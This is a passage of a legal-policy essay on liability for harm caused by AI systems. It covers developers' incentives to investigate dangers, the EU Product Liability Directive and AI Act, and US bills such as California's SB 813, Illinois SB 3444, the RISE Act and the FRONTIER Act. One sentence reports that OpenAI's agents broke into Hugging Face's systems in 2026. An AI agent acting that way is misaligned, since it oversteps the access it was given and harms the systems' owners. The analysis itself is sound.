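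Ramakrishnan believes negligence still covers part of this problem. A developer can be careless just by releasing a model it knows may behave dangerously in ways it can't predict, and he doubts that a jury would accept unpredictability as an excuse. He found no AI developer that had tried that defence against a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour. The risk of being found negligent gives developers a reason to delay a release, but not necessarily to identify the unknown danger, especially if the discovery would help someone sue them.

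### Rules that protect safety information

The law can make investigation less risky by keeping some safety information out of lawsuits, but this can deprive victims of evidence.

The federal rule against using later repairs as proof of fault hinders plaintiffs relatively little. A patient harmed by a chatbot can still point to a safeguard added after his injury to show that it was feasible, if the company denies this. Federal courts have generally held that the rule covers repairs but not the investigations that lead to them, so an AI developer that investigates an accident may create evidence against itself.

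Some companies have asked courts to protect internal safety reviews more broadly. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court kept the minutes of hospital staff reviews from a deceased patient's estate. Later courts have mostly been reluctant to extend this "self-critical analysis" privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an appeals court refused to apply it to a cruise company's routine safety reviews. The court thought companies had plenty of reasons to conduct such reviews without the privilege, above all to avoid being sued. It expected liability to encourage investigation, whereas Ramakrishnan fears that liability will discourage it.

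Aviation has a more limited arrangement for individuals. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally won't penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Victims lose little under this system because most reports concern events in which nobody was hurt. A similar system could work for near misses in AI, although there are so few frontier developers that removing names might not hide which company was involved.

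Hospitals prepare analyses of their errors for specialist safety organisations, and the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps these analyses confidential. Patients can still get their medical records, but they may never learn that the hospital had identified the same problem months before it hurt them. Some states have resisted this. In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a right to see records of hospital errors, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the federal Act did not take that right away. A similar law for AI would let the chatbot patient keep the transcript of his conversation, but it could hide the researchers' estimate of the danger and the safeguard they proposed, which are his best evidence of negligence.

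### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

Some hospitals have tried telling patients about errors instead of protecting the information. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began to investigate injuries, admit its mistakes and offer compensation when its care had been inadequate. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010) examined the health system's records from 1995 to 2007.

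| Measure | Before | After full implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The system's average monthly liability costs also fell by about 59 per cent. The programme may not account for all of the improvement, because malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study. The health system also insured itself and often took legal responsibility for its doctors, so it could make offers more easily than most hospitals.

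Kachalia and colleagues (2018) later compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with others that did not. Some of the four had fewer new claims or lower legal costs than expected from their earlier trends. Most other outcomes did not change significantly, and none of the four did worse. Openness therefore doesn't seem to increase a hospital's costs, though it may not reduce them as much as Michigan's figures suggest.

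Compensation may be an important part of these programmes. Many states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence but do not require any offer of payment. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, found that these laws on balance increased the risk of malpractice liability, possibly because an apology alerts patients to a mistake they would not otherwise have noticed.

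An AI developer that announces a flaw could face a similar risk. A hospital usually tells one patient about one injury, whereas a developer might alert thousands of people who had never connected their losses with its model. The hospital studies also cover disclosure after an injury, so they don't show whether liability discourages companies from looking for dangers beforehand.

### Making ignorance more expensive

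Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making it more costly for developers not to investigate. A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay damages beyond the victim's loss if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harmful incident. It could also owe extra damages if it had not hired competent, independent evaluators to look for that kind of risk. After certain catastrophes, its directors and senior managers would be personally liable if it had not used such evaluators. He also suggests penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable company was using.

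In the example, doubling the damages for an untested model would give the developer a financial reason to test, because the expected cost of not testing would rise from $8 million to $16 million, slightly more than the $15 million cost of testing. But if the developer thought there was only a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, damages would have to be more than 14 times the harm. Penalising companies that don't hire independent evaluators is more promising for unfamiliar dangers, because the developer doesn't have to guess which test will matter, but the penalty would still apply only after a victim had won a case.

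Personal liability could influence directors even when the damages would bankrupt the company, but insurance might weaken that effect. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors paid out of their own pockets. A law meant to change directors' behaviour would probably have to limit what their insurance could cover.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough. A company that must pay compensation for the harm it causes will always have some reason to avoid evidence of that harm, and extra damages do little to deter a company that can't pay the ordinary ones. In 2024 he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026 he had concluded that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that developers should have a legal duty to investigate and reduce the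 risks. Government officials or independent private experts would need the legal power to check that developers were doing this competently before anyone was harmed, which goes well beyond the Illinois audit. Outside investigators would also need the freedom to choose their own tests, so that they could find dangers the developer had missed or preferred not to look for.

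## The European Union's link between product liability and safety rules

A developer that skips a test can leave an injured person with little evidence to bring to court. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will partly address this. It requires courts to presume that a product was defective if it did not meet certain compulsory safety rules or if its maker withheld evidence, unless the maker proves otherwise. For AI, many of those rules are in the EU's AI Act. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026.

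A directive sets out what the national laws of the EU's 27 member states must achieve. Under this one, those laws generally may not be stricter or more lenient than its text.

### Products, defendants and losses

American courts disagree about whether software is a product, but the directive lists it as one. Nicolas (2026) explains in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German law implementing the directive covers apps, cloud services and AI systems. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives a model away to attract business probably can't use this exception, because the directive treats free supply in the course of business like a sale.

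It is less clear whether the directive covers bad advice from a chatbot, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer could argue that the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's bad medical advice. An injured patient could reply that the software produced the advice, so the defect is in the software. The patient's argument seems stronger, but courts have yet to apply the new rules to this question.

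A system that controls equipment is a simpler case. Suppose an AI system that manages the pressure in a city's gas pipes lets the pressure rise too far, and a boiler explodes, injuring a resident and destroying her house. She has never dealt with the company that sold the system, but the directive protects anyone who suffers a kind of damage it covers, whether or not they bought the product.

A claimant can sue the system's manufacturer, which includes a company that puts its own name on a system someone else built. If the fault came from a component, such as a frontier model inside the system, the claimant can sue the component's maker too. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are also liable. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then markets it also counts as a manufacturer. Distributors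 and some online platforms become liable if they can't name a responsible company in the EU within a month. The list of liable parties does not include bodies that certify products.

The manufacturer can't use its terms of sale to limit what it owes an injured person. It also doesn't owe less because an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. This could matter a good deal in AI cases, since a criminal's involvement can defeat a similar claim in the United States.

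The directive is less generous about which losses count:

| Loss | Recoverable under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The resident's burns, and psychological harm that a doctor recognises | Yes |
| Her lost wages while she recovers | Yes, because they result from the injury |
| Her pain and suffering | If national law allows it |
| Her house | Yes |
| Family photographs stored on her computer | Yes, because she did not use them for work |
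| Ovens in the bakery next door | No, if the baker used them only for business |
| A week's sales at an undamaged café on the closed street | No, because the loss is purely financial |

A claim by the bank-account holder whose savings a model stole would probably fail for the same reason as the café's. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly notes that companies selling AI agents under their own brands must pay for injuries but not for lost money. People with excluded losses can still sue under national law, but they usually have to prove fault.

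For the losses it does cover, the directive removes some old limits. The 1985 rules excluded the first €500 of property damage and let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products at €70 million or more. The new directive allows neither. The cap could have mattered for AI, because one flaw can affect every copy of a model.

### What the AI Act requires beforehand

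The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that marks exams, sorts job applications or helps keep critical infrastructure safe. The gas system would be in the last group.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most uses on the Act's list, the provider does the assessment itself and signs a declaration that the system complies, so the gas company could approve its own system. An independent certifier, known as a notified body, takes part mainly when the system is a certain type of biometric system or belongs to a product, such as a lift,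 that already needs outside certification.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must evaluate a model in this category with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red teaming). It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it does not need a licence to release the model.

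Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code calls for independent outside evaluators as well as internal tests, but it makes exceptions, such as when a developer can't find qualified evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must also decide under the code who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that this management works.

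The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. About three weeks later, the Commission asked companies for details of their safety practices, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance (interviewed in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The Office can also fine companies, but a fine doesn't compensate the people they have hurt.

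### A claim when the company followed the rules

Suppose the gas system went on sale in 2028, with both laws fully in force, and the company met every requirement of the AI Act. The resident must prove that the system was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

A company's compliance with safety rules helps its defence but does not decide the case. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. A system can meet every written rule and still fail the second test. The court must consider safety requirements alongside other circumstances, including whether the product keeps learning after its release and how it can be expected to interact with other products. This last factor could help people harmed by two AI systems that are dangerous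 only in combination, if the combination was reasonably foreseeable. Compliance is a complete defence only if the legal requirement caused the defect. For example, a company would not be liable for an explosion if a regulation had forbidden the valve that would have prevented it.

Article 9 helps the resident find out what went wrong. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps a fire investigator's report, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also make the company present the material in a form she can understand, which would help if the evidence is millions of lines of logs.

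American claimants already have broad rights to evidence, but many Europeans don't. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new disclosure duty goes beyond its existing law. The law firm also warns companies that many EU countries do not treat messages from in-house lawyers as privileged. In those countries, a claimant might be able to obtain legal advice like that given to Meta's researchers by its lawyers, without first having to show that the advice furthered misconduct.

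The AI Act makes the evidence more likely to exist. It requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, which is also the directive's normal deadline for claims. But providers may delete some logs after six months. The resident has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so those logs could be gone even if she sues on time.

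If the documents don't explain the failure, Article 10 offers other ways to prove the claim. For example, the court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use. A control system that raises gas pressure until a boiler explodes seems a clear case. This presumption resembles the stronger version of the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law.

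If the failure is subtler, experts might disagree about what happened inside a neural network. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if the resident would find them excessively difficult to prove and shows that they are likely. Technical complexity alone is therefore not enough. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", according to Reed Smith, and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits it.

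As Chambers' *Defective by design* explains, the Court of Justice had already held in 2015 that pacemakers from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. The same reasoning could make safety evaluations strong evidence, because a test that found a dangerously high failure rate would apply to every copy of a model.

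Once the resident has established a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused her damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. This presumption would help the patient injured by the chatbot, who fell just short of proving causation in negligence, because he would not have to show what the missing safeguard would have done. If a court accepted that the chatbot was a defective product, he could argue that an overdose is a typical result of dangerous advice about doses.

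The gas company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also use the "development risk" defence in Article 11 by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Showing that its own engineers didn't know is not enough. If an outside researcher had already published a method that would have revealed the flaw, the defence would probably fail. Independent evaluations of AI therefore make it harder for every developer to use this defence.

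EU countries can modify the defence that no test could have found a product's flaw. Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany will keep it for most products. A Finnish victim could therefore recover damages for such a flaw.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for software that they can still update. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the gas company learned of the flaw in 2029 and did nothing, it could not defend itself by showing that the system seemed safe in 2028.

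### The same claim when the company broke the rules

If the company never ran the robustness tests that the AI Act required, the resident can cite the missing tests as a breach of a mandatory safety requirement. The court must presume that the system was defective if the requirement was meant to prevent this type of damage. An explosion is a typical result of faulty pressure control, so the court would probably presume causation too. She might win without an expert who can explain the neural network.

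The company could still rebut the presumption of defect. If the missing tests concerned extreme cold and the explosion happened in July, it might show that the omission had nothing to do with the accident. But it would have to prove this, and a company that ran no tests may have little evidence.

A court must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence it was ordered to produce. This deters companies from hiding bad results, but it can't make them produce results from a test they never ran. The AI Act fills this gap where it requires a test, because a missing record is then evidence that the company broke the law.

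This changes the earlier calculation in which ignorance cost a developer $8 million on average and testing cost it $15 million. If the presumption raised the chance of recovery against an untested product from 20 to 60 per cent, ignorance would cost

60% × $40 million = $24 million

and testing would be cheaper. In that example, the presumption gives the developer a reason to test as long as it raises the chance of recovery above 37.5 per cent.

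The presumption applies only to tests that the law requires. A court can order a developer to disclose the results of voluntary tests, so the developer's lawyers may still prefer that it not run them.

It is also unclear whether breaking the rules for general-purpose models would trigger the presumption. The test under the directive is whether the product meets safety requirements that protect against the victim's type of damage. A duty to evaluate a model governs the developer's conduct and is meant to control large-scale ("systemic") risks. A developer could argue that skipping an evaluation is not evidence of whether its model was safe for an individual user. Victims could answer that a model nobody has evaluated is not fit for release, and that systemic risks include risks to people's health.

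The same problem arises with reporting duties. Since 11 September 2026, companies have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A late warning breaks the law, but it doesn't make the product unsafe.

### Delays in both laws

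In May 2026, the European Union corrected the directive's start date, so that it covers products marketed after 8 December instead of after 9 December. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 rules, even if they injure someone years later. This could cause disputes about which rules apply to AI models that developers have updated many times. The directive restarts the ten-year deadline when a product returns to the market after a substantial modification, so a heavily changed model may well count as new.

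All member states were supposed to put the directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's survey from late summer found that most were far from ready:

| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
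| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since enacted the law, which its parliament passed on 8 October and the official gazette published on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

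Victims in a country that misses the deadline will be worse off. A directive does not directly bind private companies, so these victims will have to sue under the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite it. The victims may also have a claim against the state for the delay.

The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, have also been delayed. A simplification package known as the AI omnibus moved the date to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including the gas system, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts. The package did not postpone the duty to evaluate general-purpose models.

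For about a year, the new liability rules will apply without most of the AI safety rules they were meant to work with. The omnibus gave companies more time to prepare, but it removed what might have been the victims' easiest way to prove a case. If the gas system went on sale in January 2027, the AI Act would not yet require the robustness tests, so skipping them would not create a presumption of defect. The resident could still rely on an obvious malfunction or on other safety laws. Systems marketed before the new date will also stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly.

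### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have applied to people and companies that used AI as well as those that made it. It would also have covered any loss that national law already recognised. That could include purely financial losses and discrimination, which the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

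If an AI system rejects a woman's job application because its provider trained it on biased data, the Product Liability Directive doesn't help her, since she has no physical injury. Under ordinary fault-based law, her hardest task would be to show that the provider's carelessness affected the decision, because she can't see how the training data influenced it.

The proposal would have helped her in two ways. First, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it, if her claim was plausible and she had made reasonable efforts to get the evidence herself. If they refused, the court would have presumed that they had breached the relevant duty of care. Second, the court would have presumed that the provider's fault caused the system's decision if she proved that the provider had breached a duty meant to prevent this type of harm, that the breach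 was reasonably likely to have influenced the decision, and that the decision had caused her a loss. The provider could have rebutted either presumption.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's wider effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

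The argument resumed in October 2026, when the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over it in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the proposal to be reinstated. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that AI companies should answer for harm as other manufacturers do. She wants a new law that would also cover testing and development.

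In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks unaided. Uuk argues that existing law does not fully protect European people and businesses when large developers' experiments go wrong. The Product Liability Directive compensates only natural persons, so businesses cannot claim under it.

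Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that Europe needs less regulation. She said the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which have not yet taken effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has also said the Act is sufficient to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. According to Uuk, however, Axel Voss, a German centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the withdrawn proposal, is among those who see gaps in the law and has criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act.

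Kokalari's point about the AI Act addresses only part of the complaint, because the Act can prevent harm and punish companies but doesn't give victims damages. A better reason to wait is that no court has yet applied the new Product Liability Directive, and its presumptions may already solve many problems of proof for people with physical injuries. Waiting will not help people whose losses the Directive excludes, such as the job applicant, the café owner and the bank-account holder.

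Reviving the 2022 proposal would help some of them more than others. It would have made fault easier to prove but left each country to decide which losses can be compensated. French law allows claims for purely financial loss fairly readily, while German law allows them only in limited circumstances. The bank-account holder might therefore recover her savings under French law but not under German law.

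## What legal protection passing an audit should give

In the EU, a company can follow every safety rule and still have to pay for the harm its product causes. American lawmakers have considered giving AI developers more protection, usually in return for passing an outside audit or publishing a safety plan. The options range from letting a jury hear about the audit to barring the lawsuit.

The table shows how each, from weakest to strongest, would affect the claim of the patient injured by the chatbot. In this example, an independent auditor approved the company's safety practices before release, even though the company had left out the safeguard its researchers proposed. Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state law, including the tort law under which the patient would sue.

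| Protection for the developer | The patient's position |
|---|---|
| The audit is evidence of care | The jury weighs the audit against the company's own test report |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | He must produce evidence of carelessness, and the test report probably qualifies |
| Immunity unless the company was reckless | He must prove that the company consciously ignored a serious risk |
| Pre-emption | He can't bring any state claim that the federal law displaces, however careless the company was |

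Immunity with an exception for recklessness still rules out claims for ordinary negligence, and it rewards companies for not knowing about dangers. The patient has some chance of proving recklessness because the company had measured the danger and knew how to reduce it. If the company had never run the test, he would struggle to show that it knew of any danger.

### Why obeying a safety law is not a complete defence

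If a company breaks a safety statute without a good excuse, most American courts treat the violation itself as negligence, provided the legislature meant the statute to prevent that kind of accident. Lawyers call this negligence *per se*. Some states, including California, only presume negligence and let the company rebut it. But a company that obeys the statute can still be negligent. For example, someone who drives at the speed limit in thick fog is still careless.

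Legislators write minimum rules for ordinary situations, often years before an accident. A company may know about a danger that legislators never considered, and courts expect the company to act on what it knows.

Some states have given companies more protection. Texas presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk. The claimant can overcome this presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government. Michigan went further in the 1990s by giving drug companies almost complete immunity for FDA-approved drugs, but it repealed that law in 2023. Both laws relied on a federal standard or approval. AI models have neither, so a similar law for AI would have to rely on something else, such as a private audit.

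### Approved devices and approved drugs

The Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) shows how much legal protection can depend on the wording of a federal statute. A balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The FDA had approved the catheter after its most demanding review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. Congress had barred states from imposing device safety requirements that differed from the federal ones or added to them. The court held that a jury verdict against the design would impose such a requirement, so Riegel's main claims failed. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

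In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a jury award of more than $6 million to Diana Levine, a musician who lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The jury had found the drug's warnings inadequate, even though the FDA had approved the label. Congress had not written a clause expressly pre-empting state lawsuits over prescription drugs. Wyeth, the drug's maker, could also have strengthened the label without waiting for the FDA's permission, so it could have obeyed both federal and state law. The court added that lawsuits can uncover dangers that the FDA has missed.

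*Riegel* is a poor model for protecting AI developers. Once the FDA has approved a high-risk device, the manufacturer generally can't make a change that affects safety without the agency's permission, so a jury that demands a different design is contradicting the regulator. An AI developer can change its model or safeguards whenever it likes, as Wyeth could with its label. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that federal law didn't pre-empt design claims over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared through a lighter review averaging 20 hours. The FDA had mainly checked whether the part was equivalent to an older one, which didn't establish that it was safe. An audit of whether a developer has followed its own safety framework doesn't establish that its product is safe either.

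### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California considered several of these options in a single bill, SB 813. The March 2025 version would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A certificate valid at the time of an injury would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

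The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, criticised the bill's legal protection as near-total immunity. The bill would have protected companies that used a certified system as well as the one that built it. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. The committee also thought that companies would avoid examining certified systems so that nobody could show they had caused harm on purpose.

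The bill's opponents had different reasons. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent claimants, argued that a defence based on certification would be unnecessary if the certifier's standards were good, because a court could already treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. If the standards were poor, they argued, the defence would do harm by costing injured people their rights. Three advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity, objected that even a reckless developer would escape liability. Industry groups also opposed the bill, but the committee quoted them objecting to vague terms, such as "heightened care", and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

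The attorneys make a good argument, but they overlook how long a verdict can take. A careful developer with a sound certificate might win only after years of litigation, and its investors might not wait that long.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had used due care. Unlike the defence, the presumption did not cover companies that only used the system. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this version, which the Judiciary Committee had approved by 10 votes to none.

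This protection was much weaker than it may sound. In a negligence case, the claimant already has to prove that the developer was careless. The amendment let the claimant overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, and the chatbot patient could have used the company's test report. The presumption would have been a bigger obstacle for someone who had no internal documents and hoped that an obvious malfunction would be enough to reach a jury. It also applied only to whether the developer had taken enough care, so it might not have affected a strict product liability claim, which the original defence would have blocked.

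Even the presumption did not last. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), by January 2026 the bill focused on creating a state commission on AI standards and independent verification organisations (IVOs), private or academic auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risk. A clause on lawsuits returned in July, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists it among changes made in response to comments from interested groups.

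The bill became law on 9 September 2026, without the commission. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

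That is close to what courts would probably have done anyway. But the wording refers to an audit that someone has performed, whether or not the developer passed it, so a claimant could use a bad audit against the developer. Failing to comply with one of the law's standards also doesn't by itself create liability, which protects developers from a claim of negligence *per se*. It is less clear which audits will count. Under earlier versions, the commission would have written safety standards for AI systems, whereas under the final law the agency mainly sets criteria for choosing auditors. Courts may have to decide whether the agency has "identified" an existing technical standard by merely considering it.

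### Immunity without an audit

An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would have given developers stronger protection from liability in return for less scrutiny. It would have applied only to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to have helped someone create or use a weapon of mass destruction, or have done something on its own that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would have been liable only if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

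To qualify for legal protection, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a summary of its test results. It could redact both documents. The developer had to state in the protocol whether outsiders would assess the risks, but it could state that none would. It did not need new documents if it reasonably expected no important difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

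The threshold would have allowed negligence suits if a careless developer's model seriously injured 99 people, but barred them if it injured 100. Shavell's framework suggests the opposite policy, since a developer's assets may already limit what it pays for a catastrophe and so weaken its incentive to be careful. The shield would have weakened that incentive further.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed another, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and made them liable when their models seriously harmed children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intentional or reckless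 conduct was an unusually low standard for a highly dangerous activity. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible".

Illinois then passed SB 315, which requires annual audits and leaves victims' other legal rights in place. Both companies supported the law, so they accepted audits there without getting protection from liability in return.

The argument for immunity is better for the federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, because somebody else usually remains responsible. The bill's immunity covers mistakes by an AI product that a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses to serve a client. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from her office, says the bill creates "predictable standards" without "blanket immunity", because professionals stay responsible for the advice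 they give.

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) makes a developer immune from state claims unless it was reckless or committed wilful misconduct or fraud. In return, the developer must publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour and a technical description of the product, including how the developer evaluated it. It may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must explain each redaction in writing. It must also warn professionals about known weaknesses.

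These duties could help a doctor choose a safer product, but nobody outside the company has to check what it publishes. The bill's definition of "error" also includes false output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so the immunity would cover some of the clearest cases of negligence. Suppose an AI system that normally calculates doses correctly gives a doctor one wrong answer that looks plausible. If a careful doctor would have trusted it, the patient can't recover damages from the doctor for negligence or from the developer.

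The duty to update leaves another gap. A developer that discovers a serious new flaw has 30 days to revise its documents, and it keeps its immunity for injuries that occur during that time unless its conduct was reckless or worse. Thirty days is a long time to leave a known flaw in a product used by thousands of doctors.

### Pre-emption in Congress

Congress could also protect developers by overriding state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the draft would also have required large developers to undergo audits twice a year and shielded the auditors from liability. More than 200 state legislators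 from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would require every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a federally licensed IVO. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that the IVO would assess every six months whether the developer's safety practices were adequate. This assessment would go further than the Illinois audit, which checks whether a developer has followed its own rules.

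The bill's immunity clause protects the independent verification organization (IVO) but not the developer it assesses. The pre-emption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also seems to leave most tort claims intact. It stops states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risks. But it preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, which would include negligence and product liability law.

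Disputes could still arise if a claimant argued that a developer was negligent for not hiring a second evaluator or not publishing an alarming result. The developer could reply that a verdict on that ground would impose a state requirement on auditing or disclosure, as the verdict in *Riegel* would have imposed one on the catheter. The exception for general laws should defeat this argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by saying that common-law claims survive. It is also unclear whether the word "new" would spare existing state laws, such as the Illinois audit requirement.

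A developer could pass the federal assessment and still be negligent. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would cost less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $4 billion, and a $50 million safeguard would reduce that loss by $1 billion. The model could pass the federal test without the safeguard, even though leaving it out would plainly be negligent. If Congress later made passing the assessment a defence, developers could skip some precautions that are worth far more than they cost.

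A draft under negotiation in the Senate could affect victims more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A federal duty of care could help victims if they could sue over a breach. If only the government could enforce it, and the draft also displaced state tort claims, victims could be worse off than they are now. Law360 reported that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers in October, and that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks the same day.

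### What a shield does to the two developers

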